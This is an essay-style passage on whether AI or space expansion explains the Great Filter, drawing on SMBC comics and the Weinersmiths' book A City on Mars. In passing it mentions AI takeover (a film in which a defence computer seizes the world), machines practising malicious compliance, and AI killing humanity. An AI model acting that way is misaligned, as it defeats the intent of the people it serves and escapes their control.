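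Sergey Ivliev replies in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that an AI with no interest in prestige could still want backups. Let p be the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys a civilization confined to one place, V the value it puts on its survival, and c the cost of sending copies of its knowledge elsewhere. Backups are worthwhile if

pV > c.

Ivliev thinks c would be tiny. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. A square-kilometre collector near Earth receives roughly that much solar energy in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years.

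The inequality leaves out the possibility that a distant copy changes its goals and becomes a rival. If r is the chance that the backups work and d is the expected damage from rivals, the condition becomes prV > c + d, and a cautious AI might well conclude that it isn't met. Popov's AI could therefore rationally stay home. But Ivliev's stronger point still holds, because different AIs would have different goals and only one of them has to accept the risk.

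Quiet machines could explain the empty sky without requiring every civilization to restrain itself. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) describes AIs that spread almost everywhere but work so diffusely that they leave no detectable footprint. They stay quiet because visible activity would waste resources, not because they are hiding, and they would probably consider unrelated biological life neither a threat nor a resource. This explanation doesn't require any civilization to have died, so it gives little support to Garrett's warning. Ivliev also expects expansion to be quiet, but he thinks old machine civilizations would have left at least a few artifacts near us, so he concludes that they probably never arose within reach. On his account, the filter comes before a civilization can run self-extending industry in space, so AI could be one of its causes.

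Several LessWrong commenters proposed instead that we don't see such machines coming because they expand so fast, as in the grabby aliens model. A machine spreading at 99.9% of the speed of light would cross 100,000 light years and arrive only about a century after its light. Others answered that if life were common and expansion this fast, most civilizations with empty skies would have arisen much earlier than ours. Either way, AI would not be a filter, because the machines would themselves be spreading through space.

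*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same silence. It suggests that machines never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonizing the galaxy, and that civilizations die out as their populations decline. But a probe without consciousness could still copy itself and follow instructions long after its makers were gone, so the silence is weak evidence about whether machines become conscious.

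### SMBC's AI strips and their readers

SMBC's wordless strip "A Short History of Tool Use" depicts something like Garrett's fear of machines that redesign themselves. *link smbc discusses the singularity* describes a human applying a wrench to a rock, then a chain of linked wrenches to a tower, and then a similar chain to the human's own head. Finally the chain forms a loop. This seems to show tools improving their user and then improving themselves without a human. The strip shows a possible loss of control but leaves open whether anyone is harmed. A LessWrong reader objected that it alludes to the singularity, the point at which self-improving AI exceeds human understanding, without really discussing it. The reader also doubted that newcomers to the idea would understand the comic.

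An earlier strip about the singularity had a mixed reception there. The user dclayh, who called SMBC very funny, complained that its author had plainly not read "the proper Eliezer essay(s)" about life after the singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays shaped the forum. No one who replied identified the essays dclayh meant or explained what the comic got wrong. One commenter found the strip "quite (half unintentionally) insightful", another welcomed a break from heavier posts, and several argued about whether a link to a comic deserved its own post. *Comic about the Singularity* records a link to the thread from a later comment in January 2010, so the complaint is at least that old and doesn't show what Weinersmith has read since.

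The strip "Align" was received more warmly. The user who shared it on LessWrong linked to Weinersmith's Patreon page and recommended following him for his occasional comics about AI and robots. The title appears to refer to alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. In the hovertext, someone proposes inventing new bigotries faster than "they" can learn to live in harmony. If "they" are AIs, the joke is that the machines are becoming morally better than their makers want, which reverses the usual worry.

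Many of the AI jokes have little to do with extinction. The hovertext in SMBC Wiki's *Robot-horror*, from March 2015, describes robot romantic comedies in which everyone easily finds a perfect mate. Language Log's *The humanities as preparation for the End Times* includes an undated strip in whose hovertext Weinersmith responds to the fear that AI endangers poets by doubting that any poetry journal has more readers than contributors.

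Control is a more common subject in the strips from 2026. In *PhD-level intelligence?*, Liberman (2026) shared one in May. In its hovertext, Weinersmith admits that people in the field have probably been making the same joke for 20 years. The strip reminded one reader of *The Forbin Project*, a film in which a defence computer takes over the world. *Prompt* (Weinersmith, 2026), published on 2 August, has the hovertext "Hope you like malicious compliance!" Malicious compliance means obeying an instruction to the letter in order to defeat its purpose, so a machine that did this could cause a disaster without disobeying anyone. In the hovertext of "Wants", published two days later, someone who is apparently no longer in charge jokingly assures a robot overlord that they have no fetish for robot overlords.

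## What Weinersmith argues outside the comic about space and human survival

Weinersmith's fullest account of his own views on space is *A City on Mars* (2023), which he wrote with his wife, the behavioural ecologist Kelly Weinersmith. They began as enthusiasts who expected space settlements soon and wanted to write about how to govern them. About two years into the research, they had found so many problems that they changed their thesis. Publishers Weekly quotes their conclusion that "there is no urgent need to settle space" and reports that they expect the practical obstacles to take centuries to overcome.

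Weinersmith has made no known statement in his own voice about the Fermi paradox, Hanson or Bostrom. His nearest link to Hanson is that he illustrated *Open Borders* (2019) by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, where Hanson also teaches, but that doesn't show that Weinersmith has read Hanson on the filter. *A City on Mars* (2023), which he wrote with Kelly Weinersmith, does cover the last step of Hanson's argument, expansion through space, and discusses whether a second home would protect humanity from extinction.

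### Mars as insurance

In 2024, Weinersmith gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on using their careers to tackle global problems. He imagined a budget for getting humanity through the next century and said the share for space settlement was "probably zero".

A settlement insures humanity only if it can survive without Earth. Weinersmith thinks this would take about a million people, and perhaps several orders of magnitude more, because the settlement would need a complete economy. *A City on Mars* reviews estimates for such an economy that range from 100,000 people to a billion, the lowest of which assumes great advances in AI and robotics. *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement* (Skran, 2024) gives the book's figure for avoiding inbreeding as only thousands or tens of thousands.

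Microchips are one example of why the economy is so hard to reproduce. Making them takes a global industry and a lot of water, but they weigh so little that settlers would import them. Cheaper rockets make it easier to found a town on Mars, but they also make imports cheaper, which gives settlers less reason to become independent. Independence would require someone to pay for factories that lose money for as long as Earth survives.

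The settlers would also need a sealed ecosystem for food and air. The largest trial so far was Biosphere 2, a greenhouse in Arizona where eight people spent two years in the early 1990s on 3.14 acres. They lost a lot of weight, spent most of their time producing food, and at one point needed oxygen from outside. At the same 0.4 acres per person, a million people would need about 1,600 square kilometres, roughly twice the area of Singapore. Weinersmith warns that the true figure could be higher or lower. The Biosphere 2 crew didn't have to build the greenhouse, and its electricity came from the grid.

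He considers reproduction one of the hardest problems. Astronauts in orbit lose around 1% of their bone density a month in places such as the hips, even with intense exercise, and nobody has stayed in orbit longer than 437 days. Mars has about two-fifths of Earth's gravity, and nobody knows whether that is enough to prevent the loss. A settlement needs children who grow up healthy enough to have healthy children, so research on this would take decades even with unlimited money.

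When the 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested that AI might speed everything up, Weinersmith agreed that it could, for instance by finding a drug against bone loss, and said he could no longer predict what AI would look like in five years. But he argued that a society able to give every settler the equivalent of 100 robot butlers would have the same technology on Earth. Going to Mars would then be an "aesthetic choice", and the urgent task would be to survive until then.

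In Lux Capital's undated podcast *Astronauts all lie, but the biggest lie is that we will colonize*, Weinersmith also says that a large bunker or a city on the sea floor could keep some people alive through an asteroid impact or a nuclear war for much less money. The Biologist's *A City On Mars* quotes the book's claim that Earth would still be the better planet after a nuclear war, "even with zombies and werewolves". A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog argues that a few billion dollars is a reasonable price for reducing existential risk, but leaves open whether Mars is the best use of the money.

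Bunkers would not help against a hostile AI, and Weinersmith doubts that Mars would either. He told Lux Capital that "once AI has murdered us all, they can go for Mars too". This remark, his most direct about AI as an extinction risk, goes against Garrett's hope that separate settlements could outlive an AI disaster and fits Hanson's objection to AI as the filter. In 2024 he wondered whether AI would be regulated only after a robot had started killing people, but he also saw a danger in writing rules before anyone knows what needs regulating.

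Even Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and one of the best-known advocates of settling Mars, rejects the crudest form of the insurance argument. In his hostile review, *Why We Should Settle Mars* (Quillette, 2023), he praises the authors for ridiculing some "silly and/or morally repugnant" arguments, including the argument that space would let some people survive after humanity had destroyed the Earth and everyone else on it.

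### Whether expansion adds danger

The book's more surprising claim is that settling the solar system could make extinction more likely. Part of the argument is simple physics. An object moving at 3 kilometres per second carries about as much kinetic energy as its own weight in TNT. That energy grows with the square of speed, so an object in low orbit, at nearly 8 kilometres per second, carries as much as about seven times its weight in TNT. In Scientific American's *Can We Even Have Babies in Space?*, Weinersmith summarises the problem as more objects moving at high speed under the control of more people.

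Asteroids are the extreme case. Weinersmith cites a 1994 paper in which Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney adds that asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs arrive only once in 50 to 100 million years, a chance of between one in a million and one in 500,000 per century. Learning to move such asteroids reduces the danger from them only if the chance that somebody causes an impact, on purpose or by mistake, is even lower. This comparison leaves out the benefit of stopping smaller asteroids, which hit more often.

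Zubrin replies that no army would want an asteroid as a weapon, because it would take decades to arrive. The target country would see it coming years ahead, and missiles could destroy the attacker in the meantime. The target might even nudge the asteroid back towards the attacker. This is a good answer about governments, but it does less to answer Weinersmith, who told 80,000 Hours that for the near future he worried more about accidents, terrorism and wars on Earth fought with equipment in space.

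He also worries about war between planets in the long run. Armies have avoided nuclear, chemical and biological weapons partly because the effects can spread back to the user. Fallout on Mars would not harm anyone on Earth, so that reason for restraint would disappear. He doesn't expect such a war soon, since Earth could easily destroy any early settlement.

Skran, the chief operating officer of the National Space Society, which campaigns for settlement, answers that fear of retaliation would still restrain both sides. Many settlers would live underground to avoid radiation, in effect in bunkers. An attack across the solar system would take weeks or years, whereas missiles on Earth arrive within half an hour.

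Skran seems to have the stronger argument if the only concern is extinction. Suppose that two self-sufficient planets each have a 1% chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone there, and that these disasters are unrelated. The chance that both populations die out in the same century is then one in 10,000. A war that killed everyone on both planets would need a probability of nearly 1% per century to cancel the benefit. But the benefit begins only when Mars can survive without Earth, and for the first few centuries settlement would only add whatever danger it brings.

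The Weinersmiths' more immediate worry is a scramble for the Moon. The places there with ice and almost constant sunlight are small, and Weinersmith estimates that the ice covers only hundreds of acres. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory, but the United States reads it as letting them use up the resources. Under the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that NASA launched in 2020, countries can also ask others to keep out of a "safety zone" around a base. The Weinersmiths were still discussing the Moon's limited good land in January 2026, in Living on Earth's *A City on Mars and the Perils of Settling Space (Cont'd)* (2026).

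Zubrin asks why anyone would fight over space if it is worthless, and why we would need laws to stop settlement if it is impossible. Weinersmith answers that countries want prestige. The Soviet satellite Sputnik was a shiny ball with a battery and a transmitter, yet it changed opinion around the world, and he thinks governments have since valued feats in space more than their practical use justifies. Countries can fight over things that will never repay the expense. Zubrin also overstates the book's position, since the authors think settlement is very difficult and far off but not impossible.

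### Whether to wait

The authors take one version of the insurance argument more seriously. In this version, which they call the cathedral of survival, a second home for humanity might take many generations to build, like a medieval cathedral, and that could be a reason to start now. shkspr.mobi's *Book Review* quotes a hopeful passage about the people who lay "the first few bricks" and never see the spire.

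Their conclusion is much less hopeful. As Skran quotes it, they would build the cathedral if war and terrorism "hadn't existed for ages", if we could control what falls through our atmosphere, or if we could settle a faraway star. Otherwise, they write, settling the solar system "will likely increase the danger". Weinersmith calls his policy "wait and go big". It would begin with a new legal regime and decades of research on reproduction and sealed ecosystems, and end with a large settlement instead of a small, vulnerable one.

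They also reject the view that space settlement is a private matter. In an interview with the Museum of Flight, they contrast owning a hot tub, which is nobody else's business, with keeping a nuclear weapon in the garage. They say settlement isn't quite like the hot tub because it could worsen the conflict between China and the United States, which would affect everyone.

Skran's main objection is that waiting is dangerous too. Nobody knows how long humanity will remain able to settle space. Hurrying won't help if that time is very short and isn't needed if it is very long. In between, we succeed only if we hurry, so hurrying seems the better choice. He adds that with a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, waiting 500 years gives a 50% chance of dying out first. The correct figure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, which is still high.

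This argument assumes that hurrying adds no danger of its own, which is exactly what the Weinersmiths dispute. Let *r* be the yearly risk of extinction without settlement and *d* the extra yearly risk from building settlements in a hurry. Suppose that building takes *T* years, that waiting delays the start by *W* years, and that settlement would be safe after the wait. Waiting then gives the better chance of reaching independence only if

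dT > rW.

If *r* is Skran's 1 in 1,000, building takes 200 years and the wait lasts 500 years, *d* would have to exceed 1 in 400 a year. If the wait is 100 years, the threshold falls to 1 in 2,000. Nobody has good estimates of these risks. But the formula shows that the authors weaken their case when they ask for an end to war and terrorism, because that could make the wait endless. Their case is stronger if waiting mostly means doing research that settlers would need anyway.

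The two sides are close on the timetable. Skran expects a settlement that could survive without Earth to take centuries, and says nothing in the book surprised him. He wants to use that time to build industries in orbit and on the Moon, with secure property rights. The Weinersmiths would instead model space law on the law of the deep seabed, where an international authority decides who may mine.

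Zubrin is more optimistic. The Space Review's *The New World on Mars* reports that he sees no technological showstoppers, and a January 2025 interview with Weinersmith, summarized on Podcast Addict (2025), includes criticism of Zubrin's optimism. Better rockets are another argument for settlement. Lunan (2026), in a review for Orkney News, notes that the authors wrote before Starship, SpaceX's giant rocket, succeeded in its eleventh test flight. But they had already assumed that rockets would keep improving, so this success doesn't resolve their doubts about babies, ecosystems and law.

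### Delay, prevention and the empty sky

Most of the obstacles the book describes would delay space settlement rather than prevent it. A delay of centuries matters a great deal to anyone planning a city on Mars, but it cannot explain why we see no other civilizations. Even if every civilization needed 100,000 years to settle its first neighbouring planet, the older ones would have had billions of years left. Reason's *Should Humans Settle Mars?* sums up the authors' answer to whether we can settle space as "not any time soon". Weinersmith also told 80,000 Hours that he found the idea of humanity someday having the rest of the universe "quite compelling", and that the question was whether early settlement would help us get it.

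He is more pessimistic about reaching other stars, which matters more to the filter argument because distant astronomers would hardly notice a city on Mars. In the same interview, he said that people "made of meat" would probably never make the trip, except perhaps as pets of some future intelligence. If this is true of every biological species, it is a permanent barrier to them, but it wouldn't stop machines. Weinersmith thought that sending minds in some other form might be the way to go. The self-reproducing machines that Hanson expects don't need food, air or gravity, and they don't have to raise children, so the book's best arguments against settling Mars hardly apply to machines spreading through a galaxy.

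The economic obstacles are a similarly limited explanation for the silence. Weinersmith sees no profit in mining the Moon or the asteroids, and he points out that natural resources make up only a few per cent of the world's wealth. That gives most people a reason to stay home. But the hot tub argument comes from enthusiasts who would go to space even without a profit, and Hanson's reasoning requires only a few of them. A law could stop them, but it would explain the silence only if nearly every civilization passed one and kept enforcing it forever.

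The claim that expansion is dangerous comes closest to a late filter. A civilization might learn to move asteroids and fight between planets long before it could reach another star, and might destroy itself in between. If this dangerous period lasted 1,000 years, the risk of extinction would have to be about 1.4% per year almost everywhere for only one civilization in a million to survive. Weinersmith doesn't claim anything close to this, and he told 80,000 Hours that he didn't expect rivalry in space to cause even a third world war.
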